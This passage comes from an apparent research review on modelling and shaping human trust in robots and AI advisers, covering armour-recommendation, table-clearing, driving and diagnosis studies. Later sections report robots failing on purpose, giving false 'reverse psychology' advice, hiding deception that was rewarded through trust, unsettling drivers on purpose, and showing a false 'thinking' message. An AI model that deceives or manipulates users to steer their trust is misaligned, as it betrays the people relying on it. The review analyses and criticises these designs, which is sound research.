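The best outcome would be low trust when the robot recommends light armour and high trust when it recommends heavy armour, so a person who sees only the recommendation should wear heavy armour everywhere. This takes 7 seconds per building, while following every recommendation takes an average of 8. Someone who always knew whether gunmen were present would need only 5, so the largest possible gain comes from helping people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

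An earlier paper, *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Reid and Jain, 2019), compared a policy designed for trust with one designed for good decisions, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action given the current belief. In the experiment, 81 people searched buildings with a robot that was right 80% of the time. Wearing protective gear raised the search time from 5 to 15 seconds, but an injury without it added two minutes. One policy chose reports to avoid low trust and high workload. The other also penalised wrong decisions, with a penalty ten times as large for an injury as for wearing the gear unnecessarily.

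The policy designed to build trust did not make people follow the robot significantly more often. With the policy that penalised wrong decisions, people had significantly fewer injuries but took longer to respond. The number of correct decisions did not differ significantly, so people probably avoided some injuries by wearing the gear more often when they did not need it. This is sensible because an injury takes up much more time than wearing the gear.

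Both policies also shortened missions compared with a baseline mission with a randomly chosen level of transparency. That result is less convincing, because everyone did the baseline mission first and may simply have improved with practice. The comparison between the two policies does not have this problem, since their order was random. Akash and colleagues conclude that raising trust is not always beneficial and that designers should aim for good task performance.

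### Choosing a report

In the later armour experiment, the total reward combines the time lost through armour choices with the time people take to respond:

$$R = \zeta R_T + (1-\zeta) R_W$$

Here $R_T$ is minus the expected cost in the table above, $R_W$ is minus the expected response time, and the weight $\zeta$ sets their relative importance. Because both are in seconds, every second counts equally with a weight of 0.50, which matches the participants' goal of searching all the buildings as fast as possible. A second lost through an armour choice counts about 10 times as much as a second spent deciding with a weight of 0.91, and 19 times as much with a weight of 0.95.

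An invented example shows how the weight can change the robot's choice. The robot is about to recommend light armour to someone who probably has high trust. The full report is more likely to make this person doubt the recommendation, but also more likely to give them a high workload.

| | Short report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of high trust when the person responds | 75% | 58% |
| Chance of high workload | 50% | 70% |
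| Expected time for the search and any injury | 8.47 seconds | 8.14 seconds |
| Expected response time | 1.84 seconds | 2.29 seconds |
| Weighted cost if $\zeta$ = 0.50 | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Weighted cost if $\zeta$ = 0.91 | 7.87 | 7.61 |

With a weight of 0.50, the short report has the lower cost. With a weight of 0.91, the full report does.

This example covers only one building, but a report also affects trust at later buildings. The full calculation therefore includes future rewards, weighting each building's reward 6.25% less than the previous one's. The robot's future recommendations and errors are unknown, so the calculation averages over them, with half of the recommendations for light armour and 30% wrong.

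Solving a POMDP exactly can take too long when there are many actions and observations. Akash and colleagues use a shortcut called Q-MDP, which calculates the value of each action as if trust and workload were visible, then averages these values using the current belief about them. This assumes that all uncertainty about the person will disappear after the next action, so the value of a report doesn't include what the system could learn from the person's response. The omission matters little for trust in the armour task, where any response leaves almost no uncertainty about trust, but it could matter in a task where behaviour is harder to interpret.

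The policies they obtained differ as the example suggests:

- With a weight of 0.50, the robot mostly gives the middle report and never gives the full one, because the full report takes people too long. It uses the short report in some situations, such as when it recommends heavy armour to someone with high trust and low workload after a correct recommendation.
- With weights of 0.91 and 0.95, the robot gives the full report when the person very probably has high trust. This gives someone who might otherwise follow blindly a chance to check. The full report appears more often with the higher weight.

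### Testing the policies on people

Akash and colleagues tested the three policies on new participants. In one study, 100 people each completed one mission with the 0.50 policy, one with the 0.95 policy and one with only full reports. In a second study, 97 people had the 0.91 policy, only middle reports or only full reports. The short-report data used for comparison came from the original 196 people.

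Among the fixed reports, the full one led to the best armour choices but the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between the fixed short and full reports on both measures, and a higher weight brought their results closer to the full report's. Compared with the fixed middle report, the 0.91 policy led to better armour choices but slower responses.

These results show that a designer can adjust the weight to trade some speed for better decisions, or the reverse. They do not show that people benefit when a robot responds to their trust. A robot that chose between short and full reports at random before each building would probably also fall between the two on both measures. A study could test for a benefit by comparing an adaptive robot with one that gives the same mix of reports in random order. If the adaptive robot did better, the timing of the reports would explain the difference.

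The team also analysed armour choices and response times separately instead of adding them up. The sum would have shown which policy produced the fastest missions, which was the participants' goal.

### What the armour model leaves out

The biggest weakness is in the reward. In the formula, the chance that someone follows a recommendation depends on their trust but not on whether the recommendation is right. Suppose the thermal images let a person spot every wrong recommendation of light armour. They refuse the 30% that are wrong and follow the rest, so their average time is

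$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 7 = 4.2 \text{ seconds}$$

The formula instead gives

$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 7 = 8.4 \text{ seconds}$$

because it assumes that the person refuses good and bad recommendations equally often. It therefore misses the main benefit of showing evidence, and makes the full report look less useful than it is. A better model would estimate how often people follow right and wrong recommendations with each type of report. The experiment recorded everything needed for this, since the researchers knew which buildings contained gunmen.

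Another problem is that Akash and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from missions in which the type of report never changed, but the adaptive robot sometimes changes it from one building to the next. A person who sees seven images after several bare verdicts might wonder what has gone wrong. Someone who stops getting the images might trust the robot less because it seems to be hiding something. The model includes neither reaction, and the team suggests retraining it on missions where the report type changes.

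The model also uses one set of probabilities for everyone. The belief can differ between two people, but the predicted effect of a full report on someone with high trust is always the same. This is a strong assumption given how much people differ in other studies. For the disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment, who hardly trusted their threat detector, a report that usually restores trust might have no effect.

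The trade-off between good decisions and low workload may not exist in other tasks. In the first part of their study, Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019) found that high transparency was always likely to increase workload, but in the 2020 experiment the effect depended on the context. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports that higher transparency improved people's accuracy, decision time and perceived workload, and also increased their trust. The difference may come from the displays, since looking through seven images takes time, while a well-designed summary can save it. If one display is better in every way, a system should always use it, because adapting the display would bring no benefit.

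### Assistance in a moving car

The same framework can describe other choices. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), for example, the action is a robot's decision to ask a person for help, which can increase trust when the task is hard. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) applies the framework to cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while the driver watches the road and takes over if necessary.

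The car can either draw coloured boxes around other cars and pedestrians or leave the driver's view of the road clear. The model's action also includes how cautiously the car stops at a junction and whether pedestrians are present, but the system controls only the boxes. It observes whether the driver takes over and where they look. Unlike in the armour model, trust and workload can influence each other in this model.

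Sixteen people drove through simulated city junctions, and the model uses data from the ten with complete, good-quality eye tracking. In the model, trust usually fell faster without the boxes, and to the same level or lower. Workload was the same or higher with the boxes.

Trust is even closer to a restatement of behaviour here than in the armour task, because drivers in the low-trust state always took over and those in the high-trust state almost never did. In the model, the probability that a driver starts with high trust is also exactly 100%.

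This study rewards the system for calibrated trust. The system gains a point when trust and reliability are both high or both low, and loses a point when they don't match. The study measures reliability by how far before the stop line the car stops. More than 15 metres counts as high, and less than 5 metres (or crossing the line) as low. But a car that stops 4 metres before the line might be safe, so the measure captures driving style more than the chance of an error.

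Some of the resulting policy makes sense. When reliability is medium or high and no pedestrians are present, the car leaves the boxes off if the driver's workload is high. When pedestrians are present and reliability is high, it can show the boxes even to a busy driver.

The policy for low reliability is harder to explain. It shows the boxes even though the model predicts that they help keep trust high, and the reward penalises high trust in these conditions. Akash and colleagues argue that the boxes let drivers make an informed decision. That may be true, but it cannot explain why the calculation selected the boxes, because the reward has no term for informed decisions.

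The policy also plans only a few seconds ahead. The model updates 25 times per second, and its discount factor makes a reward one second away worth about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away worth less than 1%. A car with this policy could respond to a driver's reaction at one junction, but it would give almost no weight to how the boxes affect trust by the end of the journey. The team did not test the policy on drivers.

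### Adding self-confidence and fitting each person

Lee's pasteurisation experiments showed that trust alone does not determine reliance. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) add self-confidence as a second hidden state. They fitted their model to data from 340 people playing a game with automated assistance. The model's action includes both the system's input to the game, which the system controls, and the player's performance, which it cannot control.

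The team used people's reports of their trust and self-confidence as well as their behaviour. This helps with the problem in the armour model, which barely distinguished trust from compliance. With separate reports, the team's model can represent someone who trusts the automation but still plays by hand.

In Gao and Lee's model, people prefer automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Williams and colleagues found that this rule did not cover every case. For example, it predicts little about a person who scores high on both or low on both. An earlier poster on the model, *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust* (2021), reports that people credited successes and failures to themselves or the automation, depending on how well they did and what the automation contributed. This would matter for choosing the form of assistance, because if a system quietly corrects a player's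 steering, the player may credit their own skill for a good score and gain self-confidence without trusting the system more.

Williams and colleagues left out the reward, so their model describes how trust and self-confidence change but does not specify how the system should act in response. Choosing a reward would be difficult because a system could reduce over-reliance by lowering a person's trust or by raising their self-confidence, and the better option would depend on whether the person can do the task well alone.

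In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) question whether a POMDP is the right tool for a task like driving. They point out that probabilistic models need large, structured datasets, and that many rely on regular measurements in separate trials. Driving is continuous, and a single driver rarely provides enough data.

Their alternative gives a range instead of a probability. It might place a driver's trust between 0.6 and 0.8, without specifying which values are more likely. A separate equation for each driver predicts how trust, perceived risk and workload change over time. Limits on the possible error keep the range as small as the driver's data allow. The system narrows the range whenever the driver switches the automation on or off, or answers an occasional question.

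Twenty people tried this in a driving simulator with construction zones along the route. The combination of states that affected reliance differed from driver to driver. One driver, for example, tended to use the automation when their perceived risk was below 0.3 and their trust was above 0.65 (on scales from 0 to 1). Accounting for states other than trust is a clear advantage over the armour model, which treats trust as the only influence on compliance.

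For 11 drivers, at least 75% of each driver's later answers overlapped with the range the system had estimated. Judging by the percentages, though, each driver probably gave only three to five answers, and some ranges were wide. For one driver with a perfect score, the range covered 38% of all possible combinations, which made a match much easier. The method also predicted drivers' reliance up to a minute ahead more accurately than a particle filter, a standard method based on probabilities, and this is stronger evidence that it works.

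The method does not yet help a system choose its form of assistance. The equations can take transparency as an input, but Jeevanandam and Jain varied only the difficulty of the route. The automation drove without errors and presented information in the same way throughout. The system would have to try different forms of assistance on a particular driver to learn how a change would affect that driver's trust.

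## What does a system do when it plans around a person's trust?

The robot in the armour task could choose only how much information to show. Other systems can also choose which job to do first, when to ask for help or what to recommend, and each choice may change how much a person trusts them later. Researchers have used POMDPs and similar methods to plan these choices. Some of the plans build trust by giving people good evidence of what a robot can do, while others involve failing on purpose or giving false advice.

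### Starting with the easy jobs

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object:

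| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To learn how trust changes, the researchers showed videos of the task to 222 people online, who chose when to step in and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. The fitted model is a linear equation:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e + \text{noise}$$

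Here $\theta$ is trust and $e$ is what just happened, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person stepped in on the glass". Each outcome has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Trust generally rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 1.4 after a success, and that they are 0.7 and 0.5 after a failure. These numbers are invented, but they follow the fitted pattern. A success raises trust from 3 to 3.8, but only from 6 to 6.2. A failure lowers it from 3 to 2.6, but from 6 to 4.7. The equation doesn't account for how much experience produced the current level of trust, so, unlike in the Beta model, a long good record doesn't reduce the effect of a late failure.

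A second equation predicts whether the person will let the robot continue. Trust determines $b$, how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with that object, and the chance that they let it continue is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\,b\,r_s + (1-b)\,r_f\,]}}$$

where $r_s$ and $r_f$ are the rewards for success and failure. Someone who gives the robot a 60% chance of success lets it take the glass 14% of the time. At 90%, they let it take the glass 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same change in belief only raises the figure from 65% to 71%. It therefore makes sense for the robot to move the bottles while trust is low and leave the glass until later.

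The bottle figures also show a flaw in the equation. Under the equation, even a person certain of success would stop the robot from moving a bottle 27% of the time, although they would gain nothing by stopping it.

Adding trust to the model also didn't improve its predictions much. It raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 3.0. A common rule of thumb requires a rise of more than 1 for each extra parameter, and the version with trust has at least three more, so the rise would have to exceed 3.

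The team then compared two robots. One planned around trust and took the bottles first and the glass last. The other ignored trust and took the objects in order of reward, starting with the glass. The robot that planned around trust earned significantly more reward, both online (101 people compared with 100, p = 0.006) and in person (10 compared with 10, p = 0.004). With this robot, people stepped in on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person.

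Yet average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that the glass-first robot gained more trust from its early successes, which made up for the extra interventions. The robot that planned around trust did better because it reached the glass after people had seen it handle easier objects. Average trust over a whole task is therefore a poor way to judge such a plan.

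Both robots succeeded every time, so stepping in always lost the team points, and a person who never checked the robot would have earned the maximum score. The experiments show that a capable robot can earn trust it deserves, but they do not test whether it can help people decide when to step in.

It is also unclear whether the robot needs to estimate trust, since one that always moved the bottles first might have done just as well. The same question applies to *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021), which used a similar model to choose routes for an automated car. On the route planned around trust, the car met an oncoming truck, then an obstacle, then a pedestrian crossing the road. The comparison route reversed this order. In a driving simulator, with 11 people on each route, drivers on the route planned around trust took over less often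 and earned a higher total reward.

On that route, however, trust rose at the truck and on an empty stretch of road, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car could handle both. In an earlier online study with 100 people, trust predicted takeovers much better than it did in the table-clearing task, raising the log-likelihood by 87.

### Failing on purpose

Too much trust becomes a problem when the robot is likely to fail. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. The average reward for letting it try is

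$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (-9) = -7.8$$

so the person should step in. The best plan was at first to reach for the glass immediately, since people are most likely to step in at the start.

The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The robot now tries the can first to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If the person lets it take the can, it drops the bottles on purpose and then reaches for the glass, and by then the person will probably stop it.

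Dropping all three bottles loses the robot at most 0.9 points of reward, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot take the glass. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, that likelihood would have to fall by about 38 percentage points. The behaviour therefore depends on the robot having a task it can fail at without losing much reward.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant, but in a simulation, enough runs can make any difference significant. As in the armour task, aiming for the highest trust did not give the best performance. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on anyone, so it is unknown whether real people would respond to dropped bottles as the model predicts.

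The robot also had no better way to warn people than failing on purpose, because the arm could not speak. If it could say "I will probably drop the glass", and the person took the glass and left the rest to the robot, the team would earn up to 2.9 points.

### Asking for help

A robot that might fail can also ask the person to do the job. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot that collects items from grocery shelves. A supervisor watches through cameras and can take over with a joystick. The robot succeeds on 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle is in its way. The team earns 3 points if the robot collects the item and 1 if it asks for help. The team loses 4 points if the robot fails and gets nothing if the supervisor interrupts.

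The researchers fitted a POMDP to data from 33 students, treating trust as either high or low. On hard trials, people with high trust let the robot continue 94% of the time, compared with 43% for people with low trust. In the best policy, the robot never asks for help on easy trials, but on hard trials it asks when the probability of high trust is below about 0.73.

Mangalindan and colleagues describe this policy as building trust when trust is low. But the same threshold comes from looking at the current trial alone. If the supervisor does not interrupt, a hard trial earns an average of $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points. If $b$ is the probability of high trust, acting earns more than asking when

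$$1.25\,[\,0.94\,b + 0.43\,(1-b)\,] > 1$$

which is true when $b$ is above 0.73. Planning for future trust therefore seems to make almost no difference to when the robot asks. The policy responds to trust, but it hardly tries to shape it.

The evidence that asking raises trust is also weak. In the model, a request on a hard trial has an estimated 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

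Even if the estimate is right, acting repairs low trust faster than asking for help. A supervisor with low trust lets the robot try 43% of the time, and the robot succeeds in three-quarters of those attempts. By the model's estimates, a success restores trust 64% of the time, and trust is high after 12% of failures or interruptions. Acting therefore has a 29% chance of restoring trust, more than twice the chance for asking, though the estimates behind this figure are also very uncertain. Asking is better at protecting trust that is already high. A failure on a hard trial turns high trust low about a third of the time, whereas a request for help leaves it intact.

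In a second experiment, 18 people worked with a robot that followed this policy and with one that never asked for help. Their average trust score was 44 beforehand, 44.9 after working with the robot that never asked and 50.7 after working with the one that sometimes did. The difference between the robots was significant (p = 0.03). This is better evidence that asking can help. But a robot that hands over hard jobs also has fewer chances to fail in front of people, which alone could explain the higher trust.

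The median score was 84 with the policy and 69 with the robot that never asked. Mangalindan and colleagues chose that comparison because, in their first experiment's data, acting on a hard trial earned 1.02 points on average and asking earned 1. Since these averages are so close, a robot that always asks on hard trials would have been an equally good comparison, and it would need no model of trust.

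We can use the researchers' figures to predict how such a robot would have done. Each person completed 20 easy and 20 hard trials, and an easy trial earned about 2.79 points.

| Policy | Predicted average score |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 76 |
| Always ask on hard trials | 76 |
| Any policy, if nobody ever interrupts | At most 81 |

The actual median was above the highest prediction for one robot and below the prediction for the other, so some of the 15-point gap may be due to chance variation in how often the robot succeeded. If a robot that always asked on hard trials also beat the one that never asked, the benefit could come from handing over hard trials, without tracking trust.

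A follow-up has the same gap. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave supervisors a second task, keeping a cursor on a moving ball. After each trial, 11 people rated their trust out of 10. On hard trials, the average was 7.36 after a success, 6.98 after a request for help, 6.68 after a failure and 6.29 after the person interrupted.

In the equation fitted to these ratings, trust after a request on a hard trial is 0.92 times the previous trust plus 0.52. Mangalindan and Srivastava take the positive number as a sign that asking increases trust. But the person also loses 8% of their previous trust, so a request raises trust only if it was below

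$$\frac{0.52}{1-0.92} = 6.5$$

Trust that starts at 7 drops to 6.96. A request for help therefore seems better for trust than a failure but worse than a success, and useful for repairing trust mainly when it is below average.

The robot in this study also based its decisions on how well the person was doing at the tracking task. On hard trials, it asked for help if they were tracking poorly, which let them finish tracking before they took the joystick. Only five people tested the policy. Their median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked for help.

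### Advising the opposite

A robot can also plan what to recommend. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a mission much like the armour task, in which a robot scans 15 sites and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear. Unlike the armour robot, this one can give advice that contradicts its scan. Trust follows the Beta model, with failures counting twice as much as successes.

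The robot's best plan depended on what people do when they distrust it. In both versions of the simulation, someone with a trust of 0.2 follows the robot's advice 20% of the time. The rest of the time, they use their own judgement in the "disuse" version and do the opposite of what the robot recommends in the "reverse psychology" version.

Suppose the scan finds a site safe, so the best choice is to go in without the heavy gear. If the robot gives honest advice to someone in the reverse psychology version, there is a 20% chance that they leave the gear off. If it falsely recommends the gear, the chance is 80%. A robot that maximises only the mission score will therefore give false advice. When the site turns out to be safe, the person's trust falls further, which makes false advice even more effective at the next site. The robot switches from honest to false advice when trust falls below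 roughly 0.5.

False advice cannot push people towards the right answer if they fall back on their own judgement. In the version where people did this, the robot always advised honestly.

Guo and colleagues cite research in which people used reverse psychology on each other, but they did not test whether people treat robots this way. A simple model with only two options can accidentally build in the assumption that they do, because refusing one option means taking the other. In the armour model, people with low trust refused almost every recommendation, so the same calculation could have led the robot to use reverse psychology if it had been free to choose its advice. That tactic would have failed on the cautious people whom that model misclassifies as distrustful, because they wore heavy armour whatever the robot recommended.

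Mission scores get worse when the robot misjudges people. The table shows average scores when trust starts low, at 0.33, and the robot's scans are accurate. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What distrustful people actually do | Robot expects them to do the opposite | Robot expects them to use their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the advice | −768 | −878 |
| Use their own judgement | −809 | −711 |

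Exploiting distrust gains 110 points if the robot's assumptions about people are correct and loses 98 if they are wrong. Even leaving ethics aside, a designer has little reason to take this risk without evidence about how people behave.

### Rewarding the robot for being trusted

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice turned out to be right, since correct advice raises trust. The bonus was worth about 30 points at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the last. With it, the robot gave honest advice in most situations early in the mission. The team's score barely changed if trust started at 0.67 (−801 with the bonus, −798 without), but fell from −768 to −833 if trust started at 0.33. At the final site, the robot still exploited distrust, because the bonus had nearly vanished and there were no later sites where trust would matter.

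A later method limits how much the team can lose. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, assign a value $\Phi$ to each state of trust and pay the robot for changes in that value:

$$R^t = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a site and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When these payments are added up over a mission, the values in the middle cancel out. Only the values at the start and end remain, and the start is the same whatever the robot does. The bonus can therefore distort the robot's choices only through the final state of trust, and the most it can cost the team over $N$ sites is

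$$\gamma^N\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{bonus}}[\Phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no bonus}}[\Phi]\right)$$

The two terms are the expected final values with and without the bonus. A designer can decide how much mission reward to risk, then calculate the largest bonus that stays within that limit.

In simulations, raising the limit made the robot give honest advice in more situations. With a limit of 300 points, it did so in most of them, but that limit is high for a mission where the penalty for an injury is 110 points.

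Rewarding trust can also teach a robot to hide its deception. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game called Cheat, in which players put cards face down and may lie about what they are. The robot knew whether the opponent was lying and advised its partner whether to call out "cheating". The cards were turned over, showing whether the advice had been right, only if the partner called.

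The table counts how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner.

| What the robot's reward included | Partner sees that the advice was false | Partner never finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Team score only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team score, plus trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team score, plus trust when it is low | 192 | 1,468 |

The last reward cut the number of deceptions by more than half, but the share that stayed hidden rose from 12% to 88%. False advice that nobody discovers does not lower trust, so the bonus did nothing to discourage it. Yu and colleagues present this as a good balance between trust and team performance. But when trust was low, the partner judged the opponent correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 53% when the robot gave random advice.

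They also warn that trust will collapse if people discover the deception. Their simulation doesn't include such a collapse, since false advice lowers trust by the same amounts that good advice raises it. Getting caught could therefore do much more damage than the simulation shows.

A simpler remedy is to prevent the robot from recommending anything it calculates to be wrong. The armour robot already worked this way. The team would lose some points with people who really do the opposite of what it recommends, but there would be no false advice to hide.

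### Is shaping trust manipulation?

When a robot drops a bottle on purpose to lower someone's trust, the person takes the drop as evidence of the robot's ability, unaware that it was meant to change their behaviour. One can object that this is manipulation even if it leads to a better decision.

One defence of deliberate failure is that the robot and the person share a goal. In the table-clearing task, the reward belongs to the team, so failing on purpose raises the expected reward only when it is likely to prevent a broken glass. Chen and colleagues also assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. Deliberate failure depends on this assumption, but it also gives people good reason to expect deception.

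A robot and its user may also have different goals. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, found that a robot's planning produced misleading actions when the robot modelled people as trusting. In their user study, a robot with this model got people to change their behaviour and become more involved in the task, which could benefit someone who relies too heavily on an assistive robot. But Losey and Sadigh warn that a robot whose objective differs from its user's could exploit the same trust.

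Another defence is that the robot has no neutral option, because it has to move some object first and any order will affect trust. This is a good argument for starting with the bottles, since the person sees real successes and can draw their own conclusions. It doesn't justify dropping them, because the robot could have moved them properly.

Aiming for accurate trust instead of high trust answers part of the objection. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that people's trust should match a robot's skills, and that the robot should communicate its intentions and goals clearly. Guo, Yang and Shi's method can likewise reward a robot for moving trust towards a chosen level. But the right level may differ between jobs. After the robot drops three bottles, the person should doubt its ability to handle the glass, but not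 its ability to handle bottles. The designer also needs to know the robot's actual ability, or the robot will steer people towards the wrong level of trust.

A useful test is whether a plan would still work if people knew about it. Starting with the bottles passes, because the robot could announce that it was showing what it can do. Reverse psychology fails, because a person who knew about it could work out what the robot had found. If people knew about the deliberate failures, they would treat three dropped bottles as a signal to take the glass, and the plan would become clumsy communication instead of deception.

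Some plans pass this test and are still objectionable. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for an automated car that repeatedly merges in front of a human driver. If the car predictably yields, drivers learn that they can refuse to let it in. The controller can therefore keep drivers unsure whether the car will yield, within a limit on the risk of collision. A driver who knew this would still be unsure, so the plan pressures drivers without relying on a false belief. The driver also gains nothing from yielding and may never have agreed to take part.

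Thirty people drove against three versions of the car in a simulator, with 20 merges for each. Median trust in the car's safety was 5 out of 7 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for one that switched between the two. The switching version held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one, and people trusted it significantly more.

An honest alternative would be an assertive, predictable car, so that drivers learn it will merge. Mun and colleagues simulated this and found that it held drivers back no better than the polite car. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive after being fairly sure of the car's intentions for several seconds, which largely guaranteed the result. Real drivers might yield to a car they knew would merge, but the user study did not include that version.

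## Does changing the assistance as trust changes improve decisions?

A system that cannot detect a person's trust directly can ask about it, then change its help when the reported trust is very low or very high. Raees and Papangelis report that several common interventions have a negative or at best neutral effect on appropriate reliance. These interventions might still be useful if people received them only when their trust was very low or very high, rather than all the time.

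In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested whether adjusting an AI's assistance to users' trust improves decisions in two groups. Lay people answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses. Everyone worked through 30 cases. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

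The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its accuracy. One version had well-calibrated confidence and was right 71% of the time. The other, which only lay people used, was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Without its help, lay people were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

### Trust and the next decision

People relied on the AI more when they had just reported more trust in it. At high trust, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. At low trust, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. When Srinivasan and Thomason grouped disagreements by trust rating, the correlation between the rating and each group's switch rate was 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the version of the AI.

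Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between trust and switch rate. Srinivasan and Thomason found a higher one, partly because they compared averages for at most 11 ratings, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions.

The correlation also pools everyone's decisions, so it does not show that a person's reliance follows their own trust. Suppose one doctor always rates their trust at 9 and switches in 60% of disagreements, while another always rates it at 3 and switches in 20%. Pooling their answers gives a perfect correlation, even though neither doctor's trust ever changed.

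A system that responds to trust may mainly be matching its help to stable differences between people, rather than choosing the right moment to give it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout the study. If such differences explain most of the pattern, the system could stop asking for trust ratings after the first few.

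### Arguments for and against the AI's answer

People whose last trust rating was below 5 saw a short argument for the AI's answer. People whose last rating was above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text. The supporting arguments defended whatever answer the AI had picked, so people with low trust sometimes read persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

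The table compares people at these levels of trust with people who never saw any extra text. The ranges cover the two versions of the science task and the diagnosis task.

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Under-reliance plus over-reliance | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
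| Accuracy of final answers | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The sum in the middle row is a better measure than it first appears. If $s_{\text{right}}$ is how often people switch to right advice and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often they switch to wrong advice, then

$$\text{under-reliance} + \text{over-reliance} = 1 - (s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Someone who switches to good and bad advice equally often has a sum of 100%, however much they trust the AI. The sum falls only when people get better at telling good advice from bad.

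The counter-explanations reduced the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance by more than they reduced over-reliance alone. In at least one setting, people must therefore also have rejected fewer right answers after reading reasons against those answers. Weak objections to a right answer may have reassured people that it was right, or the result may be due to chance.

Showing explanations on every question worked less well than showing them selectively. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate, and in the science task with the calibrated AI, they increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Constant counter-explanations helped less than selective ones, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant supporting explanations exposed people to so many misleading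 arguments that they stopped believing the explanations.

Another group got both kinds of text, each at a different level of trust. With the calibrated AI, this group had the highest accuracy and the lowest combined errors in both tasks.

### Pauses and a real language model

Slowing people down also helped, but only when their trust was high. In the science task, people whose trust rating was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. They made fewer combined errors and were more accurate. Cognitive forcing can therefore work when used only at selected moments, which takes less time than the constant forcing in the meal experiment.

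People with a rating below 5 saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. This did not noticeably help. The message was false, because the AI did no extra reasoning. If it had worked, it would have raised people's trust without giving them a good reason to trust the AI more.

People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Since the pause was itself helpful, some of the explanation's apparent benefit may have come from the wait. The results for the "thinking" message don't resolve this, because its delay came before people had any advice to consider.

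A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model. The model reasoned through each science question ten times. Its most common answer was the recommendation, and the share of attempts that gave that answer was the confidence figure. When their trust was low, people saw one of the arguments for the recommendation. When it was high, they saw an argument for the other answer, if any of the ten attempts had produced one. Each group had 30 people.

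| Last trust rating | Measure | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Under-reliance plus over-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Accuracy of final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |

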